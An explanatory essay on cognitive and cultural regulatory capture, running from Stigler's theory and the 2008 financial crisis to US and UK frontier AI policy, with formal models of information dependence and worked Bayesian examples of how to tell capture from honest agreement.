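# Cultural and cognitive capture of officials in US and UK frontier AI policy

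## What capture without bribery means

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry repeatedly steers policy away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists long explained it by self-interest, with firms offering money, votes or future jobs in return for favourable rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, several scholars and officials argued that this explanation did not fit what had gone wrong in banking. The regulators seemed to have sincerely believed much of what the banks believed, and few seemed to have sold their decisions. This came to be called cognitive capture or cultural capture.

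Critics now make a similar charge against US and UK officials who set policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Officials" here includes ministers, political appointees, civil servants, legislators and their staff. Developers, the companies that train these models, hold much of the information officials need. Whether this has distorted policy is a factual question, but it is hard to ask clearly because people use "capture" for everything from corruption to ordinary disagreement.

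### Capture as a purchase

The standard account of material capture, which works through money, budgets or future jobs, comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. His 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* proposed that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, and that its design and operation mainly serve them. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce people, which they lack themselves. Stigler listed four things they ask for: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. He expected most industries to prefer barriers over cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it.

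In this market, a political party sells favours to an industry in return for votes and resources, including campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. Voters rarely stop the trade because each of them loses only a little from any one favour, too little to justify the effort of finding out about it.

Stigler's best illustration is the regulation of trucks. By the early 1930s, trucks had begun to take freight from the railways, and every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks were a weaker threat over long distances) and where the roads were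 better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler acknowledged that a second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave much weaker results.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have identified it with the idea ever since. A fiftieth-anniversary retrospective in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses and gives the famous "as a rule" sentence as the main example. The small role of beliefs in the theory matters most for the later debate. Stigler thought it as pointless to scold the Interstate Commerce Commission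 for favouring the railways as to scold a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, the commissioners would act differently only if someone changed what they were rewarded for.

### A stricter definition

By 2008 commentators were blaming capture for almost any regulatory failure. Carpenter and Moss's edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) proposed a stricter definition: an industry has captured regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly directs the law or its application away from the public interest and towards its own. One bad ruling is not enough to show capture. Neither is a rule that profits firms, since it may also serve the public or may help the industry by mistake. The editors knew that this standard of proof would miss some real cases, but they accepted this because they thought false diagnoses were more common.

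Carpenter and Moss illustrate the difficulty of proving capture with a much-quoted letter from 1892. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older the commission grew, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it records only what one interested party expected to happen. Carpenter and Moss also see in it an early hint of cultural capture. Olney expected the commissioners to adopt the railways' outlook, and he said nothing about paying them.

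The same editors grade capture by the harm it does. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new law and a new agency in place of the old ones. Under weak capture, the industry's influence harms the public, but the regulation still does more good than harm. The grade depends on the result, so a regulator who cared only about the industry could still produce weak capture if the rules left the public better off. In the volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter judge that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and they suspect that strong capture is far less common.

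Stigler described industries that wanted rules to keep rivals out, but banks before 2008 mostly wanted fewer rules. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when organised firms succeed in making a regulation, or its enforcement, weaker than lawmakers intended or than would serve the public interest. They think influence over officials' assumptions and vocabulary is better suited to weakening regulation than to keeping rivals out. Every firm in an industry can support a message of lighter regulation, whereas a barrier to entry creates conflict between the firms that gain from it and those that lose.

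### Why 2008 was a hard case

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the legal scholar James Kwak (2014), opens with a lawsuit that looks at first like plain capture. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees that she said broke California law. During the litigation the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main federal regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, this classification meant that Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had placed its card business for the state's favourable regulation.

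At the Supreme Court, twenty-five states and several consumer organisations backed Smiley, while fifteen states, the American Bankers Association and the OCC backed Citibank. In 1996 the Court deferred to the OCC and ruled for Citibank, though it acknowledged that the lawsuit seemed to have prompted the OCC's rule.

In 2003 the OCC made two more proposals, this time to widen preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. It received more than 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the great majority opposed the proposals, as did most respondents in every category except a residual group from the banking industry. The OCC changed some details but kept the core of the proposals. Kwak discusses these episodes alongside others from the same period. The Securities and Exchange Commission let big investment banks use their internal models to calculate how much capital they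 held against losses, and the Office of Thrift Supervision seemed to try to attract fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation.

All this is surprisingly hard to fit to the strict definition. A bank that follows one set of fee rules instead of fifty may be able to lend more cheaply, so an honest regulator could have thought the late-fee rule good for borrowers. The OCC might even have decided what "interest" meant purely by reading the statute. And the crash does not prove that the policies were bad decisions given what was known at the time. Kwak doubts that the crisis was a fluke, and he thinks some conduct very hard to defend, such as the thrift regulator's decision to let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection so that it looked healthier than it was. But he concedes that the public interest was too unsettled for anyone to say that financial deregulation as a whole went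 against it.

The bribery model also did not explain regulators' motives well. ProMarket notes, in an introduction to its interview with Kwak, that no evidence showed regulators knowingly acting against the public or taking the industry's money to do so. Kwak guesses that many of them sincerely thought deregulation was right. That leaves open where the belief came from and why the errors so often favoured the banks.

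### Buiter's charge against the Federal Reserve

In August 2008, before the worst of the crisis, Willem Buiter told the annual gathering of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the US Federal Reserve suffered from "cognitive regulatory capture". Buiter, a professor at the London School of Economics and a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, made the argument in *Central banks and financial crises* (2008). He meant that the officials in charge of a public body absorb, "as if by osmosis", the aims, interests and view of reality of the industry they oversee, without anyone having to bribe or blackmail them. He wrote that the Fed listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears.

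Buiter based the charge mainly on two episodes. The first was the near-collapse in 1998 of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose creditors rescued it in a deal brokered by the New York Fed. Buiter objected less to the rescue than to the interest-rate cuts that followed in October and November. The second was the Fed's rate cut of 0.75 percentage points in January 2008. European share prices had slumped on Monday the 21st, while American markets were closed for a holiday, and traders feared the same in New York. The Fed agreed on the cut that day at an unscheduled meeting and announced it the next day, outside normal hours. Buiter could find no news other than the slump that would explain the timing. He added that the French bank Société Générale was apparently selling off a rogue trader's positions, which might have caused the slump.

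A central bank has good reasons to watch share prices. When they fall, households are poorer and firms invest less, and the fall may also be an early sign of a downturn. Buiter admitted that this made his hypothesis difficult to test. He claimed that the Fed had cut interest rates by more than those effects could justify. He based this on his reading of the historical record and on counterfactuals he thought plausible, without a formal estimate.

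Buiter's other evidence came from the Fed's emergency lending. From March 2008 the Fed lent to securities dealers against assets that often had no market price, and it let the dealer's own clearing bank value them. Buiter saw this as an open invitation to pass off bad collateral as good. He criticised the European Central Bank for secrecy, but it at least set such values itself.

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Fed, replied as the paper's discussant. The Atlanta Fed's macroblog, in *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008), described his defence of the Fed as witty and as forthright as the attack. He told a story about a Dutch boy who finds a leak in a dike. The boy decides that plugging it would only reward the shoddy builders and the people who chose to live on a flood plain, so he walks on, and drowns with the rest of the town. Blinder was saying that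 Buiter's concern with moral hazard, the encouragement that a rescue gives to future recklessness, has to wait in an emergency. Buiter was not persuaded, and in the revised paper he thanked Blinder for showing that one can be extremely funny and quite wrong on the substance. If Blinder was right, the Fed's help for Wall Street needs no special theory of belief, because a central bank with no sympathy for bankers would have done much the same.

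The January cut had other explanations. The Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) cited worsening financial markets, tighter credit for some businesses and households, a deepening fall in housing and a softer labour market. A column on VoxEU suggested that the rate-setters may have wanted to show that they could move rates faster than in their usual small steps. Later events supported Blinder's view more than Buiter's on this point. Economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research eventually dated the start of the US recession to December 2007, the month before the cut. Buiter's revised paper, in which he accused Wall Street of exaggerating the danger to the wider economy, is dated 14 September 2008, the day before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy.

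The complaint about collateral is stronger, because an emergency explains why the Fed lent but not why it let the borrower's agent price the collateral. But Buiter says this was apparently the Fed's standard arrangement with the dealers, so habit would explain it about as well as capture does.

Adair Turner, who chaired the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, also used the phrase "cognitive capture". According to Kwak, Turner told staff of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in November 2010 that regulators tended to solve problems together with a bank instead of enforcing the existing rules. This is a way of working rather than a set of beliefs, which is what Buiter had described, but it could plausibly lead to such beliefs, since a supervisor who spends every day on a bank's problems may well start to see them as the bank does.

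### A state of belief and the routes to it

Cognitive capture is a state of belief in which an official has adopted the industry's aims and picture of reality as their own. Cultural capture is Kwak's term for influence through group identity, status and relationships, which is one way of producing that state. Either can occur without the other. An official with no friends in an industry might adopt its outlook because nearly all the available data came from it, while another might dine with its executives every week and remain unpersuaded.

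Kwak is concerned about the extra weight a claim gains from the person who makes it, not about lobbyists who win by argument and evidence. He admits that it will usually be impossible to prove that this extra weight was the deciding factor, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs, and social influence works best on beliefs that already have a respectable case behind them. He still thinks it would be a mistake to ignore it, since a government that guards only against bribery is unprotected against other kinds of influence.

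A further difficulty is that Buiter's osmosis can happen without anyone intending it. Carpenter and Moss accept that an official may not be fully aware of how far an industry has shaped their conduct. But they require the same evidence for cultural capture as for every other kind, which is that the policy harmed the public and that the firms deliberately set out to shape the climate of opinion for their own benefit. A change in intellectual fashion that happens to suit the banks does not qualify. Kwak largely agrees. He argues that an industry can set out to make its regulators identify with it, and that the result may then be capture in the full sense. At other times, he argues, the same social influence only tips the choice between policies that are all defensible. An official can therefore think like the industry without the industry having captured policy.

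### Stretching the idea to frontier AI

Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture is most likely where people see an industry as good or as the future, and where the subject is so technical that outsiders tend to accept what they hear. He thought technology met the first condition. But he pointed out that technology companies often face powerful opponents, such as the telecoms firms that fought them over net neutrality, while almost nobody with influence had opposed the housing boom. Frontier AI meets both conditions, though its developers face more organised opposition on some issues than on others.

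The institutions match less well. Banking had regulators with binding powers, while much US and UK AI policy comes from ministers, political appointees, legislators, and government institutes that test models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It started without legal power to demand access to a model or block a release, so it has worked by agreement with developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. Under voluntary agreements, it evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.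 The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact in government for that testing.

The concept of capture still applies to AI policy. Carpenter and Moss say their definition covers legislatures as well as agencies, and state legislatures passed the truck limits that Stigler studied. But the evidence is different. Where there are few binding rules to weaken, capture would show up in a bill that ministers promise and never introduce, or in a testing programme that skips a risk developers would rather not discuss. Such omissions are harder to trace to anyone's action than a rule about late fees.

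It also becomes harder to say what the public interest was. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one way to define it is by the statutes a legislature has passed, so that capture means drifting from what the legislature intended. Where no statute covers frontier AI, a critic has to state and defend another account of what policy would serve the public. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when voters have approved it than when an agency brings it about alone. If a president campaigns on lighter rules and then delivers them, party ideology is an obvious alternative to capture as an explanation.

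The definitions of strong and weak capture also need some adjustment, because both compare a regulation with having none. For a testing institute, the question is whether the government still learns something useful from its work, even if developers influence what the institute gets to see. If so, any capture is weak. If developers persuaded a government not to legislate at all, there would be no regulation to assess, and the only possible comparison would be with the law it might have passed.

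## How to tell capture from honest agreement

Suppose an official argues against a law that would force developers to test new models before release, and the developers have argued the same thing. The official may have absorbed the developers' outlook, or may have been persuaded by their good evidence. The official may also have distrusted regulation long before meeting anyone from an AI company, or may be carrying out an elected minister's policy without holding any strong view. Any of these could lead the official to write the same memo, which is usually all that outsiders see.

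Real cases often mix these causes. Kwak finds all of them at work in the United States before 2008. Academic finance seemed to justify free markets, and conservative think tanks promoted them. Presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already wanted looser rules. Kwak claims only that cultural capture probably helped. He acknowledges that social influence cannot by itself explain why deregulation went so far in those decades, since people have always been open to it. He suggests that its effects grew stronger as financial products became newer and more complex, as industry spent more on lobbying, and as the pay gap widened between bankers and the officials who supervised them.

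Psychologists can separate motives in a laboratory by changing one thing at a time, but researchers studying a banking rule cannot repeat the decision with a regulator who has different friends. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" conceded this identification problem, which is the difficulty of telling which of several possible causes produced a result. He added that it is hard to find data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

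He studies cultural capture anyway because rules against bribery do not stop it and interest groups have every incentive to attempt it. He also expects this kind of influence to last. A regulator who favours a bank for money would change sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted an idea partly for its prestige may not know why they hold it, so neither more money nor a good argument will easily change their mind.

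Occasionally, something close to direct evidence of capture emerges. Kwak's example comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of ABACUS, a mortgage-linked investment created by Goldman Sachs. James Kidney, a veteran lawyer at the agency, wanted to pursue senior Goldman executives, but his colleagues opposed him. In emails that the journalist Jesse Eisinger later reported, the head of the team investigating such products argued for leniency, saying that defendants were mostly "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney had warned his colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people who sponsored these deals. The emails are good evidence of sympathy for the defendants, but weaker evidence that it determined the agency's decision. Kwak says he cannot judge whether the agency could have won the broader case that Kidney wanted to bring.

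### Why a win for industry proves little

Stigler told researchers to treat a policy's effects as its real purpose when those effects did not match its announced goals. The flaw, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, is that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some.

Carpenter and Moss give the example of the American workplace standard for cotton dust. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the standard once they complied with it, and he presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but inertia, broad public support or the many points at which American lawmakers can block a change would also keep a rule in place. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, describes the same weakness across the field.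 Several generations of researchers have found correlations between what industries wanted and what governments did, but few could rule out that officials were representing legitimate interests, giving sensible weight to real differences between firms, or serving a public interest that happened to coincide with the industry's.

Some well-known cases of capture have looked weaker when historians and political scientists re-examined them. Moss and Carpenter review three such cases in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers commonly blamed established stations that wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and his colleague Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs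 down and reception good.

The second case is the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that became notorious after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. Industry influenced it, but so did voters and elected legislators, who had given it aims that may have been incompatible. The third case is a study of how the federal mine safety agency responded to accidents, in which political appointees measurably affected enforcement beyond the industry's influence. Looking only at industry would have missed much of what elected politicians did in both agencies.

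A theoretical analysis by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, summarised in the same chapter, shows why capture is hard to identify in a subject as technical as AI. Where policy is complex, regulators need specialised information from business, and their decisions may seem to favour industry even when they are pursuing the public interest. Those decisions can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Critics therefore cannot infer capture only from decisions that seem to favour industry. They also have to look at how the industry tried to use its advantage in information and whether it succeeded.

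Accusations of capture are weak evidence too, because the accusers usually have a stake in the outcome. Yackee (2022) studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, and argues that those who lose a policy fight often apply the label differently from those who win. There is also no obvious neutral judge. Carpenter complained in ProMarket that there are no agreed measures or warning signs of capture, and that courts are poorly suited to judging it. He was wary even of universities, since they increasingly depend on government and corporate money.

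### What a proof would need

Carpenter and Moss compare a typical capture claim to a murder inquiry in which the neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police would want to talk to the son, but no court would convict him on that alone. To convict on their own definition of capture, so to speak, Carpenter and Moss want three things:

- a stated model of the public interest that other people could dispute and show to be wrong
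- a shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest
- action by the industry, with the intention of producing the shift, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Carpenter and Moss think the American case closest to this standard is the now-defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business. Critics argued in Senate hearings in 1975 that the board served the airlines at the public's expense. But even there, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove the last requirement, that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy.

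The public-interest benchmark is the easiest part of the case for a critic of AI policy to supply. A critic could propose, for example, that a government ought to know before a model's release whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. That is specific enough to dispute, since an opponent could answer that the testing costs more than the information is worth, or that developers can do it better themselves. "Policy should put people before profits" is too vague to serve as a benchmark, because no decision could clearly violate it.

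A policy shift is harder to establish in such a young field because there is often no settled policy to shift from. The best cases are measures that a government announced and then withdrew or diluted, since the earlier and later positions can be compared. If a government never proposed anything, its inaction may show a gap between policy and the benchmark, but it does not show that policy shifted.

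The industry's actions are often visible in consultation responses, lobbying disclosures and records of meetings, and its public arguments are usually evidence of what it wanted. AI cases are least likely to meet the requirement of causation. If developers lobbied for a decision that a new government had already promised its voters, the lobbying may have added nothing. A fair critic can often meet the first requirement, sometimes the second, and only part of the third. In those cases Carpenter and Moss would want the critic to say exactly which part is missing rather than give up the inquiry.

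### The Fed's failure without capture

Buiter had accused the Federal Reserve of absorbing Wall Street's view of reality. In *What Were They Thinking?*, Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) compared capture with three other explanations of why the Fed paid so little attention to the dangers that led to the 2008 financial crisis: Chairman Alan Greenspan's free-market ideology, unrealistic economic models, and the Fed's own routines. Their main source was the transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), where the Fed's governors and regional presidents set interest rates. The Fed releases the transcripts after five years.

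They began by counting words used at meetings between 2003 and 2007. Terms related to inflation usually came up hundreds of times, while subprime mortgages and the new credit derivatives hardly came up until 2007. But the committee had heard warnings. At a long discussion of housing in June 2005, a staff economist said that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%. The president of the Atlanta Fed reported that his supervisory staff saw "an accident waiting to happen" in the price rises in parts of Florida. Governor Susan Bies pointed out that adjustable-rate loans had risen from 16% to 50% of new mortgages in twelve months. Others found the staff presentations reassuring, and by the end of the second day Bies was "not overly concerned", because the banks had record profits and capital.

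Golub and colleagues attribute the complacency to assumptions that most of the committee shared. These members believed that monetary policy should target inflation and leave possible bubbles alone. They also believed that the self-interest of investment managers would generally prevent dangerous risks from building up, at less cost than regulation. If a bubble did burst, they thought the Fed could limit the damage afterwards, as they believed it had done after the stock market fall of 2001.

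The Fed's routines then shielded these assumptions from contrary evidence. Members spoke in turn, for about five minutes each, so a worry often got no reply. When Bies finished a turn in which she had asked some pertinent questions about the mortgage securities market, Greenspan suggested a coffee break. The staff forecasts that framed each meeting relied on a model in which house prices mattered mainly because they made consumers feel richer or poorer. Members supported those forecasts in more than 60% of their references to them. Senior staff from the bank supervision division took part in only four of the committee's meetings between 1996 and 2007. After discussing LTCM's near-collapse in September 1998 and holding one follow-up call, members mentioned the fund only twice, in passing, up to the end of 2006.

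Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) offer a similar explanation in *Seeing Like the Fed*. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they applied topic modelling, a statistical technique that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to the committee's transcripts from 2000 to 2008. Macroeconomics dominated the discussion throughout. Members discussed the housing market, subprime lending and the securities built on it as separate subjects and never connected them. Even after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the committee showed surprisingly little recognition that a serious meltdown was under way. In this account, macroeconomic theory acted as a frame, a way of describing a problem that determines in advance which questions seem natural.

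This explanation predicts details that capture does not, such as the disconnected conversations and the absence of the supervisors. Another of Golub and colleagues' counts fits badly with the idea that the Fed listened mainly to Wall Street. In the regional reports for four meetings in 2005 and 2006, contacts in manufacturing, construction and retail appeared about seven times as often as contacts in finance. But the count leaves out private conversations between officials and bankers, so it is suggestive at most.

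But the paradigm explanation does not refute capture. Golub and colleagues found no evidence of corruption, which they thought unsurprising in such public documents, but they called cognitive capture "much more plausible" and consistent with their other explanations. The belief that market discipline works better than regulation was part of the Fed's paradigm, and it also suited the banks. Committee members may have taken it from graduate school, from their experience of earlier downturns or from bankers, and a transcript from 2005 cannot show which. The research on the paradigm explains why the warnings had no effect much better than it explains how the Fed came to hold that paradigm.

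### Five conditions that favour cultural capture

Kwak thinks five conditions should make cultural capture especially important. Frontier AI meets most of them, at least in part.

- Regulators closely resemble the industry's representatives. This is partly true: technical staff at the government testing institutes have much in common with the developers' researchers, but most ministers and legislators do not.
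- The industry has a notable social purpose with which regulators can identify. Frontier AI meets this condition, since developers promise medical advances and economic growth, which governments also want.
- The industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status. It has plenty of intellectual status, although some of its critics are eminent scientists too.
- Industry and regulators have many social connections. This is likely among technical specialists, who form a small community, and less clear for other officials.
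- The issues are technically complex, and it is unclear how the benefits of different policies would be shared. Frontier AI meets this condition more plainly than any of the others.

None of this shows that capture has happened. Carpenter and Moss quote one of the crime novelist P. D. James's characters, who says that every death would be suspicious if one looked only at motive, and the same is true of opportunity. The conditions also make honest agreement more likely. People with the same training tend to interpret evidence in the same way. A company's researchers may have earned their reputation by being right. A conscientious official with a hard technical question will ask the people who know most about it.

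Kwak adds that these conditions can also contribute to material capture. So even if a critic showed that an industry had improperly influenced officials, the critic could not tell from these conditions whether it had done so through friendship and prestige or through the prospect of a job. At most, the conditions justify somewhat more suspicion at the start of an inquiry.

### A worked example

The more likely a piece of evidence is under capture than under the alternatives, the more it should raise suspicion of capture. The numbers below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

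Suppose there is a 30% chance that an official has undergone cognitive capture, before anyone looks at their decisions. A captured official would agree with the industry on some question with probability 0.9. An independent official would agree with probability 0.6, because the industry is often right and many officials lean its way already. The official agrees. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance of capture:

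(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%

Out of 100 such officials, 27 captured ones and 42 independent ones would agree with the industry. Agreement therefore raises the estimated chance that an official is captured by only nine percentage points, and most of those who agree are independent.

Now suppose that independent tests later contradict the industry's claim, and the official keeps the same position. Let the probability of this whole pattern, agreeing at first and holding on afterwards, be 0.6 for a captured official and 0.1 for an independent one. The calculation starts again from 30%, because these figures already include the initial agreement:

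(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 72%

With the same numbers, evidence can also count in the official's favour. A captured official has a 0.9 probability of agreeing and a 0.6 probability of agreeing and then holding on to that view, which leaves 0.3 for agreeing and then changing their mind. For an independent official, the probability of doing this is 0.5. An official who agrees and then changes their mind therefore has only about a 20% chance of being captured, lower than at the start.

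The 72% depends heavily on the 0.1, which assumes that independent officials nearly always follow the evidence, and some will not. A person who opposes regulation on principle may dismiss an unwelcome test result without any influence from industry, and an official under orders may have to ignore it. If such people are common enough to raise the 0.1 to 0.4, the probability of capture falls from 72% back to 39%, where it stood after agreement alone. Persistence against the evidence distinguishes capture from honest persuasion well, but it does little to distinguish capture from ideology or obedience.

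The contrary evidence also has to be strong. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan argued at the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. Kwak recounts that the Fed's vice chairman and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and Fed policy did not change. Rajan turned out to be right, but his was one scholar's contested argument, which an independent official could have rejected in good faith. The Fed's refusal to change policy is therefore much weaker evidence of capture than defying a clear test result would be.

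### Observations that separate capture from its rivals

No single observation rules out every rival explanation, but several of them together can narrow the field. These are the most useful ones to look for in a policy decision:

- What did the officials believe before they dealt with developers? If they had already taken the same position in public, prior ideology is the simpler explanation.
- Did the policy change after an election, a new appointment or an instruction from the top? If so, elected leaders may have caused it, and a critic has to show what the developers added.
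- How did officials respond when independent evidence contradicted the developers? A change of position suggests that they had been honestly persuaded.
- What happened when the developers' wishes conflicted with the governing party's beliefs or its leader's stated aims? Siding with the developers there is strong evidence of industry influence, because ideology and obedience both predict the opposite.
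- Did a claim carry more weight from a developer than from an equally well-informed outsider? That would be a sign of cultural capture in Kwak's sense.
- Did people with the same evidence but little contact with the industry reach the same conclusion? If they did, the evidence itself or a shared professional paradigm may be enough to explain it.
- Do records show that developers worked for this particular change, and that officials acted on their efforts? Without such records, Carpenter and Moss's third requirement remains unmet.

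## Why officials accept claims they cannot check

Suppose a developer tells a government that its new model cannot help anyone build a weapon. The government has no test results of its own, and the official in charge may not understand the developer's. This is information dependence, in which officials rely on the companies they oversee for facts they cannot obtain or check themselves. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of it, mostly with utilities and banks in mind. In some of them, officials side with the company even though nobody has paid them or changed their views.

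### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, the working paper behind their 1991 article, Laffont and Tirole (1988) model a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which pays the firm's costs and sets the terms for both. The firm's cost per unit is β − e, where β is the cost level its technology allows, either low or high, and e is the effort its managers make to cut costs. Congress sees only the final cost, so it cannot tell whether a low cost comes from good technology or hard work. Effort costs the managers the equivalent of ψ(e) in money, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

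A firm with low-cost technology can profit from this by posing as a high-cost one. If Δ is the gap between the two values of β, the firm can match a high-cost firm's results with Δ less effort and still collect the same payment. Its gain from the pretence is

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ)

where e is now the effort that Congress asks of a high-cost firm. The game runs as follows:

1. The firm learns its β. The agency may find proof of it, or may find nothing.
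2. Congress, which knows neither the technology nor what the agency found, announces how it will pay the firm and the agency.
3. The firm and the agency can make a private deal.
4. The agency reports to Congress, the firm produces, and Congress pays.

The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof by claiming to have found nothing. If it reveals a low β, the firm loses its gain, so the firm would give up as much as Φ(e) for silence. Let λ be the friction in such deals, so that a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ). Cash is the least common kind of favour. Laffont and Tirole also mention future jobs, personal friendships and a firm's willingness to refrain from criticising the agency in public. Congress can block the deal by paying the agency a bonus B for reporting a low β, provided that

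(1 + λ)B ≥ Φ(e).

Suppose, for illustration, that ψ(e) = e²/2, Δ = 1 and λ = 0.25. If Congress asks a high-cost firm for an effort of 3, the gain from hiding is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, and the bonus must be at least 2. If Congress asks for an effort of 2, the gain falls to 1.5 and the minimum bonus to 1.2. Congress therefore asks for less effort than it otherwise would, to reduce the gain from hiding.

In equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing course alone, nobody pays a bribe. The public still loses, because it pays for the bonus and because high-cost firms do less to cut their costs, produce less and charge more. An investigator looking for bribes would find none, even though the threat of bribery had shaped the rules.

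Opposing interest groups do not necessarily cancel each other out in this model. Laffont and Tirole add local residents harmed by the firm's pollution, who also benefit when the agency hides information because an uninformed Congress settles for lower output. The better organised these residents are, the more the firm gains. Consumers who want the information disclosed have no such power, because the agency already earns its bonus by disclosing it. The result about residents depends heavily on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down.

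The closest parallel in AI would be a testing institute that found a dangerous capability and left it out of its report to ministers. The model does not cover an official who never knew the truth.

### Approving an argument one cannot follow

An official may pass on a company's claim simply to save work. In *A Theory of Soft Capture*, a regulator has to tell a political superior what type of firm it oversees. Finding out takes effort, and the firm offers a less accurate answer that takes none. If the regulator passes that answer on, it saves the effort and the firm keeps more of its advantage, so both benefit without exchanging favours.

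*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013, revised 2014) considers a regulator who is afraid of looking incompetent. Its real-world example is the Basel accords, the international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. In the 1990s banks argued that fixed capital ratios lagged behind modern risk management, and regulators let them use their own internal models instead. Some banks' capital later fell to as little as 2% of their assets, before any adjustment for risk. The economist Martin Hellwig, who coined the phrase "regulatory capture by sophistication", thought regulators were so impressed by the techniques that they forgot about the conflict of interest. Hakenes and Schnabel suggest that regulators may instead have been unwilling to admit how little they understood.

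Their model has two players, a bank and a regulator. The bank knows whether it is good or bad, but the regulator knows only that half of all banks are good. In the paper's numerical example, a good bank gets into trouble 20% of the time and a bad one 80%. Tighter regulation costs society 4.4, and a crisis at a loosely regulated bank costs 10. Leaving an unknown bank alone therefore has an expected cost of 5, so the regulator will tighten unless the bank can raise the estimated chance that it is good from 50% to at least 60%. The moves are these:

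1. The bank decides whether to search for arguments, paying a cost c for each one it examines. An argument favours the bank with probability 0.8 if the bank is good and 0.2 if it is bad. Each argument also has a complexity k between 0 and 1.
2. The bank shows the regulator one argument, or none.
3. The regulator leaves the bank alone or tightens.
4. A crisis happens or does not. The regulator's next salary then depends on how able they appear to be.

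The bank can handle arguments up to complexity S, which is 0.7 in the example. Half of regulators are able and understand every argument, while the other half understand arguments only up to complexity L, which is 0.5. The bank cannot tell which kind it faces. Regulators also set a minimum complexity, k₀, and ignore anything simpler. A high minimum makes usable arguments rarer, which discourages bad banks more than good ones because bad banks find fewer favourable arguments.

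In the first case, every regulator is able, and the minimum settles at 0.432. By the paper's formulas, about 99% of good banks and 66% of bad ones then find it worthwhile to search, and every bank that searches eventually succeeds. Good banks therefore make up exactly the required 60% of those left alone.

In this model, less able regulators make decisions as good as an able regulator's, as long as they don't mind admitting that they are less able. They announce that they will consider only arguments between 0.232 and 0.5. That range is as wide as the able regulator's range of 0.432 to 0.7, so the same banks find it worthwhile to argue.

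The harm begins when admitting that they do not understand an argument would damage regulators' careers. Less able regulators then have to copy the able ones, who in this version accept arguments with a complexity between 0.327 and 0.7. Less able regulators understand nothing above 0.5, so a bank that finds a complicated argument against itself can present it and hope they accept it. An able regulator recognises that the argument counts against the bank and tightens regulation. A less able one cannot tell, but approves anyway because refusing would reveal that they did not understand it, since an able regulator would have either accepted the argument or explained what was wrong with it.

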